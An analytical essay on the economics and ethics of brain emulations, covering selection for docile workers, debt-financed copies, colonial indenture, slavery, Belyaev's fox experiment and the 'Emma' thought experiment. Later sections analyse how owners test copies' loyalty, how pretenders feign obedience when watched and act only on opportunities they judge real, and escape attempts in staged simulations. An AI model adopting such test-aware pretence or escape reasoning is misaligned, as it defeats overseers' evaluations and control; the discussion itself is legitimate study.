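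A minimum wage would change which minds spread even if some employers broke it. If the minimum were at least $40, a lawyer willing to work for $10 would have no advantage over one who wanted $40 among employers who obeyed the law, so they would choose on ability. Employers who broke the law would favor people whose copies are happy to work in hiding. If enforcement were weak, the law might end up selecting for secretive workers instead of cheap ones.

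Hughes's worry about unions also needs some adjustment. A clan that limits its own copying does much of what a union does, and competition can make it rich. Selection works against solidarity between clans. If Ana's family and Beth's family agree to hold out for $55, each can gain by quietly supplying more lawyers, and the two families lack the trust that comes from being nearly the same person. Hughes proposed laws to protect collective bargaining and to reserve at least 30% of each emulation's computing time for its own enrichment. Such laws would matter most to workers whose clan has no scarce skill to sell.

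### Groups that accept deletion

Shulman describes a more extreme way cooperation could win. A firm that makes copies from a lawyer's best hour could also delete each copy as soon as it finishes a short job, so its workers would never be tired. He estimates this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The practice requires enormous numbers of deletions, and emulations who care mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

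Members of a superorganism wouldn't resist deletion. Some might think that a copy made last night carries on their life, so that deletion loses only a day's memories. Others might believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments.

Competition for computers would favor superorganisms. Suppose a computer that rents for $10 a year produces $10 worth of legal work when a self-concerned lawyer runs on it, and $30 worth when a superorganism uses it. The superorganism can bid up to $30 for each computer. Once the rent passes $10, the self-concerned lawyer can't afford the computer it runs on. Shulman thinks superorganisms could easily become most of the population in an unregulated market.

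Even a selfish founder might help to create emulations who care about their fellow copies. A lawyer who makes two copies of herself and cares equally about both will want them to care about each other, so she has a reason to change her descendants even if she feels nothing for her own siblings.

Hanson agrees with some of this. In *The Age of Em*, "spurs" do most of the work and cut costs by a factor of two or three. Spurs are copies that an emulation makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire by the end of it. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital starts a copy from the following morning, lets it operate until it gets tired, deletes it after the last surgery and starts again from the same morning. Alexander writes that some emulations won't mind this and will volunteer, and that the economy will leave everyone else behind.

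Hanson disputes that all this requires devotion to a group. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains more cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and the more efficient farms could win without competing farmers sharing values. Emulations have an extra advantage, because a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists. The lawyer accepts that her copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need. Clans would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules inside a clan costs little more.

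He also thinks maintaining shared values would make workers less capable. If every copy is a brief run of one central template, no copy spends long enough in a job to adapt to it, and there may be no way to merge what different copies have learned. The best all-round lawyer may be worse at tax, leases and mergers than a specialist in each. Human minds have already evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce something else, such as mental agility.

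A commenter under Hanson's post doubts that shared values are what would make copies die for each other. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, they share a value but still won't sacrifice themselves. They would have to value the group's needs above their own lives.

A contract lets an employer end a copy on schedule without relying on its devotion, but careful work in the final hour still depends on the copy's character. If a lawyer agrees at nine in the morning that her copy will stop at five, someone will stop it then, whether or not it has changed its mind. But at half past four the copy is still drafting a lease, and no employer can promise it a bonus or threaten to fire it. A copy that cares only about itself has no reason to check the last clause, while one that cares about the clan's reputation or likes leaving a document in good order will check it.

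### How much docility comes back

A free market in emulations would select for people who accept low pay, long hours and being ended early, and who let their clan decide how many copies of them exist. From the outside, they might look a lot like Caplan's humble workaholics, especially in their obedience, since a lawyer who flatters her boss and rarely criticizes anyone is easy to manage. But she obeys because customers prefer it, and her clan can move her to another firm if the boss treats her badly.

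Willingness to accept changes to one's mind might also spread. A clan that tests edits on its own members and keeps the useful ones could gain an advantage over one that refuses, and even a 10% advantage would compound quickly. A member of a superorganism may be as pliable as any slave, but the people who decide on her edits share her original values, so they have reason to reject an edit that makes her more profitable but no longer recognizably one of them. Poor clans that depended on outside investors would be less able to refuse such edits.

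Selection under self-ownership would, however, work against submitting to coercion. A lawyer who would work for anyone who threatened her would be very valuable to thieves looking for a template to steal, and each stolen copy they sold would also undercut her own clan. Someone known to stop working as soon as she realized she had been stolen would be worth much less. Thieves could still restart her until they found a lie or a threat that worked, but that costs money, and wages near subsistence would leave little to spend on it. Clans would therefore have good reason to copy people who cooperate readily with relatives and paying customers but are nearly useless to anyone who takes them by force.

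## Indentured copies that begin life in debt

A clan that can't afford hardware and training for a new member has to borrow. The member then starts life owing money, possibly to someone who could have lent it to a different clan.

In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson says the contract lawyer's copy could borrow from the original lawyer or anyone else, and the lender might share the risk, making the loan "more like a joint investment". A copy that rents its computer borrows only for training, while buying the computer adds to its initial debt but lowers its running costs.

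Ordinary humans might do much of the lending. Hanson argued that most people could get richer from emulations even as their wages fell, provided they owned shares in firms that lent to emulations and the emulations spent enough of their wages repaying the loans. A retired teacher who would be horrified to own an emulation might then live on income from a fund whose managers decide which emulations to finance.

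### What a lender looks for

A lender can influence which workers exist without owning any of them. If five clans of accountants each ask for money to make a million copies and the lender finances only one clan, the other four million copies may never run. Hanson thought investors could change the workforce's values faster than "blind" evolution, because they could pick the minds that would succeed without waiting for the rest to go broke. In his view, those were minds with "extreme and pliable values".

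Hanson uses "extreme values" to mean the values of people willing to work for the lowest wages. Suppose an emulated lawyer earns $110 a year and costs $100 to run. She can pay a lender $10 a year if she wants nothing else, but only $5 if she insists on spending $5 on books and weekends.

Hanson doesn't define "pliable", but he probably meant people whose wants adapt to a hard life. Just before using the word, he writes that once the lowest-wage minds dominate, further change depends on how fast people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. This adaptability would matter to a lender whose loan may outlast the job it paid for. But people whose wants adapt easily may also be easy to reshape on purpose. Hanson suspected that human values were varied and flexible enough for investors to find what they needed without drugs or torture.

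Even in a market without slaves, an investor might therefore look for a trait close to one part of docility, the readiness to accept changes to one's own mind. A rich clan can refuse the investor's terms and pay for its own copies, but a poor clan can copy only the members that someone will finance. It therefore has little control over which of its members multiply, even though it owns itself.

By 2016, Hanson thought lenders could get most of what owners could. *The Future of Slavery* argues that slavery hurts motivation, so the arrangements that suit typical jobs probably don't work much better under it, and concludes that "Debt should be good enough." In the earlier example, an owner who spends $3 on supervision and loses 3% of output to coercion makes $3.70 a year from the $110 lawyer. A lender could collect up to $10 from her without hiring any guards, so the owner would do better to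 let her buy her freedom on credit.

This works only if the debtor works as hard as a free worker. She has good reason to if an extra hour of work brings her release closer. If she can never pay off the debt, the extra money goes to the lender, and she has little more reason to work hard than a slave does. Debt can also be a form of slavery. According to the same post, about 0.3% of the world's people are in slavery today, mostly in debt bondage.

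### How long repayment takes

Let D be the debt, i the yearly interest rate and s the surplus, meaning what the copy can pay each year after its living costs. Interest adds iD in the first year. If s is no larger than that, the debt never falls. If s is larger, the copy clears the debt after n years, where

n = −ln(1 − iD/s) / ln(1 + i).

A copy that begins life with a $100 debt at 5% interest owes $5 in interest the first year. If it earns only $4 a year more than it costs to run, its debt grows to $101 after one year and about $120 after 14, even if it pays everything it can. A copy that earns $10 a year more than it costs to run pays off the same debt in about 14 years. If both cost $100 a year to run, one earns $104 and the other $110, so a wage difference of less than 6% determines whether a copy is released or stays in debt for life.

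| Yearly surplus | 2% interest | 5% interest | 10% interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | 35 years | never | never |
| $6 | 20 years | 37 years | never |
| $10 | 11 years | 14 years | never |
| $20 | 5 years | 6 years | 7 years |

Emulations near subsistence would mostly be in the upper rows. Hanson estimates in his blog post *Boost For Being Best* that the best emulated workers could take two to six minutes of leisure per hour of work beyond the breaks they need. If they worked through those minutes, they would earn roughly 3 to 11% more than their living costs. On costs of $100, that is a surplus of $3 to $11. At 5% interest, a copy with an $11 surplus would take 12 years to repay its debt, and one with a $3 surplus would never repay it. At a wage of $400, the top of the range in *The Age of Em*, a copy that saved everything could repay in about four months.

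A lender can also delay the release of earlier borrowers by making new loans. Suppose the $110 lawyer has paid $10 a year for five years and still owes $72. The lender then finances another batch of her copies, and the competition lowers her wage to $106. This extends her remaining repayment time from about nine years to 19.

Hanson's solution for poor emulations is to run more slowly, but this doesn't suit debtors, because interest accrues in calendar time. If the lawyer had started at half speed, her costs and earnings would both have halved, leaving a surplus of $5, all of which would have gone to interest.

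Interest rates might be very high by human standards. If an emulation economy doubled every month, as Hanson estimates on Overcoming Bias, lenders who could double their money elsewhere would expect a similar return. But an emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a human would live through about 83 years in that month, so her debt would grow by less than 1% per year she experienced. Hanson made this point in 1994, although he also expected market rates to rise if faster minds could make wealth grow faster. A slow copy borrowing in a fast economy would be in the worst position.

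A lender may not mind a debt that never ends. If the market rate is 5%, receiving $5 a year forever is worth the same as receiving $100 today, and a lender who charges more than the market rate gains more the longer the debt lasts. Lenders would therefore select copies that pay regularly, but would have little reason to care whether those copies ever paid off the debt.

### Servants who owed their passage

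Colonial indenture is a useful precedent because it also began with a debt for getting the worker to the place of work. *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital* (Galenson 1981) describes how an English emigrant signed a contract with a merchant, who shipped them to a colony and sold the contract to a planter. The planter bought the servant's labor for a term, not the person. Passage usually cost £5, and delivering a servant cost the merchant at most about £10 in total.

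Since servants all owed about the same amount, those who could earn more should have served shorter terms. Galenson tested this on contracts that English courts registered in Middlesex in 1683–84 and in London in 1718–59. He concentrated on servants under 21, because adults normally signed for four years. These are some of the differences in the London contracts, with other characteristics held equal:

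| Servant | Difference in term |
| --- | --- |
| Aged 15 instead of 20 | 26 months longer |
| Metal or building trade instead of no recorded occupation | 4 months shorter |
| Could sign their name | 1 month shorter |
| Woman | 2 months shorter |
| Bound for Antigua instead of Pennsylvania | 5 months shorter |
| Bound for Maryland instead of Pennsylvania | 4 months longer |

Galenson then used the length of the contracts to estimate what servants earned for their masters. If the debt was £10 and the interest rate 10%, an unskilled 20-year-old who served nearly five years must have produced about £2.71 a year more than he cost to keep, and a 15-year-old who served a little over seven years about £2.01. Demand also affected the length of contracts, which in the West Indies were about five months shorter when sugar prices were at their highest than when they were at their lowest.

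The surplus that repaid these debts was small. *Does Bound Labour Have To Be Coerced Labour?* (1997) cites an estimate for German servants in Pennsylvania that 80% of each year's work covered living costs, 7% funded the payment they received at the end of their term, and 13% repaid their passage. If living costs had risen by a tenth, only 5% would have been left to repay the passage, and repayment would have taken more than two and a half times as long even without interest.

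The shorter terms in the West Indies compensated servants for hard conditions and poor prospects afterward, since freed servants there had little hope of getting land. They didn't attract the best workers. Abramitzky and Braggion (2006), in *Migration and Human Capital*, used the length of 2,066 contracts to infer qualities that merchants could see but the records don't show, such as health, strength and education. Servants who went to the mainland were better than average on these qualities, and those who went to the West Indies were worse. Lenders who offered emulations harsh terms might likewise get weaker applicants, although they would need only one capable person to accept.

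The contracts rewarded maturity, skill and, to a small extent, literacy. Heavner (1978), in *Indentured Servitude*, found that buyers in Philadelphia in the early 1770s also managed risk by looking for signs that a servant was productive and reliable. Good servants seem to have kept much of the benefit of these qualities. Grubb (1985), in *The Market for Indentured Immigrants*, found that competition between recruiters in Europe removed most of the expected price differences between servants, which suggests that recruiters had to offer better terms to better workers.

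None of this evidence shows what docility was worth. The characteristics in Galenson's main analysis of the London contracts explain about 54% of the variation in contract length. Temperament could explain some of the rest, but so could physical strength and luck.

The colonies relied heavily on punishment to keep servants at work. They usually punished runaways by extending their contracts by a multiple of the time they were gone, and some colonies allowed whipping or even execution. A woman who had a child during her term had to serve longer to make up for the lost work. Servants also had a reason to stay, because only those who finished their terms received "freedom dues", an often substantial payment.

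These contracts relied heavily on force, even though people entered them willingly, because a servant got the passage before doing any work and then had an obvious reason to leave. Without some way to stop this, few merchants would have paid for anyone's voyage. *Does Bound Labour Have To Be Coerced Labour?* compares people who accept such enforcement to a driver who supports speed limits but would still like to speed. A new emulation is in a more extreme version of the servant's position, since it receives its whole existence before doing any work.

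### Clauses that move a debtor toward slavery or freedom

An indentured servant's contract had a fixed end date, so the master bore the risk of falling prices. A four-year contract would similarly protect an emulated lawyer from a growing debt, though lenders would probably ask for longer terms in return. But the end date applies to only one copy, so a lender allowed to reuse the lawyer's template can release each copy on time and start another with the full four years to serve.

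Lenders prefer different workers when they can resell the contract. A planter could sell the rest of a servant's term to anyone at any time, whereas masters generally couldn't resell craft apprentices. If a lender can't sell the lawyer's contract, he wants someone who gets along with the employer she agreed to work for. If he can sell it, he will get a better price for someone who works equally well for anybody. An owner who rents out slaves would want the same kind of worker.

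Lenders who take a share of earnings would choose differently from those who are owed a fixed amount. Suppose a steady lawyer has a surplus of $10 every year, while an ambitious one has an even chance of $30 or nothing. A lender owed $8 a year can expect $8 from the steady lawyer and an average of $4 from the ambitious one. A lender entitled to half of any surplus can expect $5 from the steady lawyer and an average of $7.50 from the ambitious one. Fixed debts therefore favor dependable people, and shares favor talented people who take risks. An unpaid debt grows when wages fall, but a share doesn't. However, a share may never end, and an investor entitled to half of someone's surplus for life will probably want a say in which jobs she takes.

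The right to copy or edit a debtor does more than any other right to make a lender her owner. He might get that right only if she defaulted and her clan had pledged its template as collateral. *The Future of Slavery* mentions people who became slaves because they failed to repay a loan, and others who served as collateral and went free when the loan was paid. If wages in one trade fell sharply, many clans could default and lose their templates in the same month.

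In his debate with Hanson, Hughes proposed banning drugs and chips that make workers loyal, as governments once banned serfdom and company towns. To protect debtors, the ban would also have to cover edits that a clan agreed to when it took out the loan, because a poor clan is least able to refuse at that point.

### When one copy defaults

A copy that lasts a day can't spend 14 years repaying a loan, so if such copies do most of the work, as Hanson expects, many long debts would have to belong to a clan of related copies. In 1994, he suggested lending to the whole clan, or refusing loans to any emulation whose clan included someone who had purposely defaulted. He noted that the law would have to allow both practices.

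Families have guaranteed workers before. Masters sometimes accepted a parent's sponsorship of an apprentice instead of a cash fee, and could sue the parent if the apprentice misbehaved, where the law allowed it. Shaker contracts from upstate New York in the 1850s and 1860s required parents to take back an apprentice who obstinately refused lawful orders, and barred them from charging for the work the child had already done.

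A lender has more reason to hold a default against a copy's clan than against a human's family. Copies in a clan start with the same character, so if one defaults, others might do the same in its position. Lenders would want to consider this even if the law forbade them to punish the whole clan.

But refusing to lend to a whole clan after a single default would be impractical for large clans. If each member of a million-strong clan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of purposely defaulting in a given year, about ten will do so, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000. Insurance would work better. Ten unpaid debts of $100 come to $1,000, or a tenth of a cent per member. Hanson suggested something similar for crimes, where the law could hold all copies responsible for what one of them did, and families could insure against fines. It is harder to insure against all the copies defaulting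 together because the wage for their one skill has collapsed.

Shared liability would give the clan a reason to choose members who repay their debts, watch them, and track down any who ran, as a lender otherwise would. A member who wanted to leave a bad job could find this as confining as having an owner, although a clan that borrows as a group can also bargain for better terms than she could get alone.

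Making someone pay for a copy's default might also be unfair. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson leaned toward treating copies mostly as separate people because they would diverge quickly. He was discussing who should count as poor, but his reasoning also applies to a lawyer who has to pay when a copy she parted from 20 years ago defaults.

### Promise-keeping and obedience

Lenders would value debtors who keep their promises, which isn't the same as being docile. Beth, the lawyer who holds out for better pay, might argue for weeks about the interest rate and then never miss a payment. Carla, who does whatever her supervisor asks, pays because the lender tells her to. If the lender orders them to stay for a year after their contracts end, Beth leaves and Carla stays. But Carla's docility is also a risk to the lender, because she might stop paying if someone more forceful told her to.

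A lender who makes his money from the agreed payments should therefore prefer Beth. One who plans to add fees or ignore the end date would prefer Carla, for much the same reason Caplan expects owners to select docile workers.

The template may have signed the contract before the copy existed. The copy remembers signing but might decide that the promise was somebody else's. Lenders would favor copies who feel bound by their template's agreements, a trait that colonial merchants never had to consider.

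Before lending, a lender could test whether an applicant's copies would try to escape the debt. He might give 100 copies of each applicant what looks like a safe chance to leave. Most of Beth's copies would stay because they had promised to, and most of Carla's would stay because nobody had told them to go. To tell the two applicants apart, the lender could then order the copies to do something the contract forbids, which Carla's copies would do and Beth's would refuse. A regulator could check whether the lender was looking for slaves by seeing which of the two he financed.

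## Whether docility that is selected or engineered lasts

A lender can test the loyalty of Carla's copies by giving them what looks like a safe chance to leave, but the test works only if they think the chance is real. If they suspect that he is watching, any who are waiting for a better moment will stay along with the loyal ones. Owners face the same problem, and theirs is worse because their workers have more reason to want to leave.

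### Why obedience is weak evidence of docility

Suppose an owner has scans of 1,000 lawyers. One hundred are docile, 200 would resist but pretend to be docile whenever they think someone is watching, and 700 openly refuse to be owned. He gives them all orders and discards everyone who disobeys. Of the 300 lawyers left, two thirds are pretenders. Repeating the test doesn't help, because both remaining groups pass every time.

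He does better if he can sometimes convince a pretender that nobody is watching. Let g be the number of docile lawyers, f the number of pretenders, and q the chance that a pretender gives herself away in one staged situation. After k staged situations, the share of pretenders is about

f(1 − q)^k / (g + f(1 − q)^k).

If q is 0.2, ten staged situations reduce the share from 67% to about 18%, and 20 reduce it to about 2%. But this assumes that every pretender eventually acts on an apparent opportunity. If half are too careful ever to do so, the share never falls below 50%, however many tests the owner runs.

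Choosing the worker who scores highest on obedience could increase the risk of selecting someone who only pretends to be docile. Docile people sometimes have bad mornings or misunderstand an order, while a pretender tries hard to look perfect. Pretending also takes self-control, foresight and a good sense of what a supervisor wants, which are useful skills in a lawyer. An owner who selects for both ability and visible obedience may therefore favor the most capable pretenders.

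Bradley and Saad compare an emulation in this position to a prisoner, who can have excellent reasons to follow the prison's rules without sharing any of its aims.

### Slaves who played the part

Historians have argued over whether the docility that slaveholders saw was real. In *Slavery* (1959), Stanley Elkins claimed that many enslaved people in the United States had the docile, childlike personality of the plantation stereotype "Sambo". He attributed this personality to slavery rather than race. He argued that American slavery was a closed system that made people childlike by leaving them dependent on a master for everything, much as Nazi concentration camps made some prisoners childlike and led them to identify with their guards.

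Critics attacked both the comparison and the conclusion. George Fredrickson and Christopher Lasch suggested in 1967 that a prison was a better comparison than a concentration camp, because prisoners often cooperate without accepting the prison's view of them. In *The Slave Community* (1972), John Blassingame used the autobiographies of former slaves to describe families, religion and friendships that masters didn't control. A man could act submissively in front of his owner and be quite different in the slave quarters. Kenneth Stampp also argued that slaves could act docile without becoming docile.

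Frederick Douglass explains in his 1845 autobiography how slaves learned to hide their discontent. A Maryland planter, Colonel Lloyd, owned so many slaves that some didn't recognize him. He once met one of them on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man said no. A few weeks later, Lloyd had him chained and sold to a Georgia trader. Douglass adds that masters sent spies among their slaves to learn their opinions, and that slaves asked about their masters therefore almost always said they were content.

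Douglass also describes docility that was real but didn't last. His owner hired him out to Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking difficult slaves. After about six months of beatings and overwork, Douglass felt that Covey had broken him completely. That August he fought back, and Covey never whipped him again. An owner who tested Douglass in July would have found no resistance, because Douglass had very little left.

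This evidence shows that many slaves feigned docility, but not how many. Most slaves who wrote autobiographies had escaped or otherwise become free, so anyone whose spirit Covey broke for good is unlikely to be among them. Also, an owner choosing a template needs only one person who fits Elkins's description.

Emulations could also be more isolated than slaves were. Much of Blassingame's case depends on the slave quarters, where people spent their evenings out of the master's sight. An owner could run an emulated lawyer who has no time off and never meets anyone except her supervisor. If Elkins was right that a closed system makes people docile, this one might do so more reliably than slavery did. But the personality he described was also lazy, irresponsible and prone to lying and stealing, and owners would not want many copies of a lawyer like that.

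### What Shulman's tests are meant to show

Shulman proposes three ways to form "clear pictures" of a saved mind's loyalties: exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of the emulation's software. He is describing members of a superorganism, who would consent to these methods, but an owner could use them without the emulation's consent.

Psychological tests are meant to show what a lawyer values and how she reasons about conflicts between her interests and the owner's. They work best on people who answer honestly. Staged situations are meant to show what she does when she believes the choice is real. When Colonel Lloyd sold a slave for answering honestly, everyone else on the plantation could learn from it. An owner of emulations has a big advantage over Lloyd because he can reset the lawyer after every test, so she never finds out which answers got an earlier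 copy deleted.

She can still work out that owners run tests. Suppose that a successful escape would be worth G to her, and that acting on a fake opportunity would cost her L. If she thinks the chance that an opportunity is real is p, it is worth taking only when

pG > (1 − p)L.

If owners stage 999 fake chances to escape for every real one and an emulated worker can't tell them apart, the probability that any given chance is real is 1 in 1,000, and she acts only if escape is worth more than 999 times what she stands to lose. Hanson expects something similar in *The Age of Em*, where emulations agree to enter occasional simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. In unusual situations, they therefore suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally.

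This makes workers more obedient but makes it harder to find out who is docile. The more strongly a pretender suspects a test, the more she acts like a docile worker, so passing reveals less about her. That may not matter to an owner who only wants the work done, but it matters if he plans to save money by monitoring her less, because she obeys only because she is monitored.

Staging convincing situations also costs money. Hanson thinks filling virtual worlds with intelligent extras would usually be too expensive. If an owner wants to know whether an emulated lawyer would join a conspiracy, he may have to pay another emulation to play the conspirator.

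Inspecting the software is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on what she chooses to reveal. It would settle the question if the owner could read her loyalties directly from the file, but Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to emulate brains while still understanding them poorly. He does expect emulations to be able to read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. That might expose a lawyer who is planning her escape during the inspection, but not necessarily one who has no plan and would still leave if given the chance.

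### Resets and value drift

A test shows what an emulated worker was like when she took it. Her values may change later, so Shulman suggests giving copies short working lives and replacing each one with a fresh copy of the saved state that passed the test.

Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning against its owner on any given day. If a million copies work every day for 20 years, about 7% of them, or 70,000, will have turned. If a million new copies are used each day instead, and each lasts only that day, about ten will turn on an average day and none of those ten will remain the next day.

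Resets don't remove resistance that the template already had. If the template is only pretending to be docile, every fresh copy will be pretending too. And if someone finds an argument that persuades the template to rebel, it should also work on the next copy, which won't have heard it before.

Besides the lost adaptation to jobs and the possible loss of mental agility, Hanson questions on Overcoming Bias whether anyone can hold values fixed while the rest of a mind learns. He thinks Shulman pictures values as something like a small file that many copies can share at almost no cost. If values are mixed up with the rest of the mind, a lawyer who spends a year on tenants' cases may take on her clients' outlook as she learns housing law. Hanson expects finding and removing such changes could be quite expensive.

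Shulman allows for some learning. A copy could study a job, and the owner could then save a new snapshot of that copy and start short-lived workers from it. The new snapshot is a slightly different person, though, so the owner would have to test her loyalty again. If the test costs $1 million, it adds $1 per worker for a snapshot with a million copies. For a specialist with only 100 copies, it adds $10,000 per worker, which is 1,000 times the $10 a year each one costs to run. Resets therefore best suit mass occupations that change slowly.

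Drift also needn't lead to rebellion. Hanson expects most working emulations to be at least 50 in subjective years, and to be more agreeable and conscientious than younger ones and less likely to lie or commit crimes. An owner might get a more dependable worker by letting her age, at least until she becomes too inflexible to compete.

### Foxes bred for tameness

Caplan expects owners to breed emulations for docility, as farmers have bred animals. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known experiment of this kind in Novosibirsk, Siberia, in 1959, breeding silver foxes only for tameness.

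He began with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut (1999) describes the selection rule in *Early Canid Domestication*. Every month until a pup is six or seven months old, an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke it. Foxes that flee or bite get the lowest grade, those that put up with handling get a middle grade, and those that wag their tails and whine get a high one. At most about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. Nobody trains the foxes, and they have little contact with people, so any tameness should come mainly from their genes.

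In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The figures for the sixth and 58th generations come from Trut's later account, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

| Generation | Share of elite foxes |
| --- | --- |
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
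| 30th to 35th (1999) | 70–80% |
| 58th (2017) | about 70% |

The foxes seem to have felt less fear rather than hidden it. After 12 generations, the resting level of stress hormones in their blood was slightly more than half that of a control group, and it had halved again by about the 30th. Their pups began to show fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks in ordinary farm foxes. When researchers moved embryos between tame mothers and mothers from a line bred for aggression, the pups behaved like their genetic mothers.

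The foxes were tame toward people but could still be aggressive. Pups snarled at each other while competing for a handler's attention. In 1974, Trut moved into a house with a tame fox called Pushinka, who followed her around like a dog. One evening Pushinka heard footsteps, ran at the night guard and barked at him, and calmed down only when she heard Trut talking to him. Similarly, an owner who wanted a docile emulated lawyer might get one who was devoted to him but hostile to others.

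Other traits changed alongside tameness. Some foxes had white patches, floppy ears, curly tails or shorter legs. The foxes also matured about a month earlier and had slightly larger litters. Belyaev believed that selecting for tameness alters genes that regulate development, and that this explains why so many domestic animals share these features, now known as the domestication syndrome. If he was right, selecting for docility may bring many other changes with it.

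### The quarrel over the foxes

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) dispute this part of the story in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They trace Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s and selected them for appearance and behavior. A 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one of these foxes in his arms. In 1928, he supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. White patches and floppy ears had appeared on the Canadian farms long before anyone in Siberia bred foxes for tameness.

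Some of the changes were also very rare. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual appeared in only 0.23% of the selected foxes and 0.17% of the unselected ones. White patches were more common, at 12% and 1%, as were curled tails, at 9% and 1%. The breeding population was small enough for chance to produce large differences, and nobody has shown that the tamer foxes in it were more likely to have these traits. Lord and colleagues looked for evidence in seven other domesticated species and found none that met all their criteria for the syndrome.

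Trut's group objected to this evaluation, as did the anthropologist Zeder (2020) in *Straw Foxes*. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020), in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, answered that the syndrome is an attractive hypothesis that needs evidence. A later study of fox skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports them on one point. In its small samples, wild foxes differ more from farmed foxes than tame farmed foxes differ from unselected ones, so much of the skull change probably happened before 1959.

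The result about behavior still stands, and Lord and colleagues accept that the tame foxes differ from the others in heritable ways. But their account changes how tame the foxes were at the start. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, describes the founders as practically wild, but if some of their ancestors would sit in a man's arms, Belyaev was concentrating a trait that was already there.

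### From breeding foxes to copying a lawyer

The experiment is good evidence that a breeder can make a population much tamer in 10 or 20 generations. But human generations last decades, and an owner of emulations would mostly choose among adults who already exist.

Trut's team estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defend themselves against people. If both parents are two standard deviations calmer than average, their pups will be roughly 0.7 standard deviations calmer than average, whereas a copy of an emulated worker would be as calm as its template.

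Copying can't produce a worker more docile than the person who was scanned. If Dmitry Belyaev, who bred foxes for tameness, had been able to copy the calmest of his 130 founders, he could have filled the farm with calm foxes in a day. But he might never have had one that licked his hand, because copying, unlike breeding, doesn't combine genes from different animals. An owner who wanted a worker more docile than anyone who volunteered to be scanned would have to train or edit one.

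The domestication syndrome is also less of a worry when the owner copies an adult. Side effects of breeding appear only in the offspring, whereas the owner can already observe a template's other traits. Editing brings the worry back, because an edit meant to reduce fear might also change other traits. The goal itself may be unclear, since biologists describe tameness in different ways. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* lists descriptions that include less aggression, less fear, weaker reactions to stress, and even poorer eyesight and hearing that make an animal notice less. A lawyer who was calm only because she noticed less would probably also miss bad clauses in contracts.

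Unlike emulated workers, foxes don't know what the test is for. A one-month-old pup that licks an experimenter isn't trying to get into the breeding program, but an emulated lawyer could fake docility because she knows what her owner wants to see and may know how the foxes were selected.

### Emma

In their story of Emma, Bradley and Saad imagine what editing a mind into obedience would involve. A company called OpenMind builds her from thousands of brain scans and puts her in virtual situations where her values conflict with humanity's interests. It often lets her think she has escaped and gives her what look like chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses wrongly, OpenMind erases the memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. Eventually she holds the company's values deeply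 and feels that they are her own.

Her loyalty at first fails under bereavement, betrayal or social exclusion. OpenMind mostly fixes this with further changes, then gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. This stage takes about 10 million subjective years, or just under two years in the laboratory. The company then tests groups of her copies for another 10 billion subjective years before releasing her for general use.

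The thought experiment about Emma illustrates how much upkeep engineered docility might need, though her compliance in it isn't evidence that the method would work. OpenMind never fully trusts its results. It keeps erasing her memory even when she behaves well, in case she has begun to form a plan, and it guards against escape around the clock although she has almost stopped trying. Her aversion to reflection might also make her worse at jobs that require her to question her judgment.

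Bradley and Saad argue that this treatment wrongs Emma in ten ways. Brainwashing is the most relevant to making a mind accept alteration. When Emma starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate minds like hers, OpenMind deletes the belief. Five other wrongs help make her compliant: the company causes her to suffer, deceives her, monitors her thoughts, destroys versions that fail, and stunts abilities such as changing her own values. The remaining four, which would be wrongs even if nobody ever edited her, are creating her for such a purpose, exploiting her labor, confining her, and denying her any political say.

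One defense Bradley and Saad consider is that OpenMind makes up for the harm by giving Emma a lot of pleasure. They doubt that a company would pay for this, since most people buy cheaper meat rather than free-range. They also deny that a benefit cancels a wrong, or that kindness to one copy makes up for destroying another.

The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse if it got there first. Bradley and Saad reply that companies help create this race when they use it as an excuse, because every company can say the same about the others.

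Bradley and Saad argue that doubts like Caplan's about whether emulations are conscious don't justify assuming that there is nobody to wrong. They say it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's below 1%, and that even 1% is far more risk than we let airlines impose on passengers.

A mind that is glad to serve is a harder case. Bradley and Saad discuss the philosopher Steve Petersen's imaginary "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes people who want above all to serve us. They reply that OpenMind couldn't build Emma this way, because it has to shape her values through a long and abusive process. They also think a servant should have the chance to reflect on her values and change them, and if she did change them, the same treatment could become wrong.

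Bradley and Saad's argument is weaker against an owner who copies a naturally docile adult than against one who engineers docility. Carla's values came from an ordinary life, and nobody frightened her into them. An owner who finds and copies her hasn't brainwashed anyone, though he may still exploit and confine her.

Emma can't consent in advance to the process that makes her agreeable, because no coherent Emma exists before it begins. A scanned volunteer does exist beforehand and could sign a form that permits edits. But unlike a patient in a drug trial, the volunteer might be unable to change their mind halfway through, because an edit could remove the wish to withdraw.

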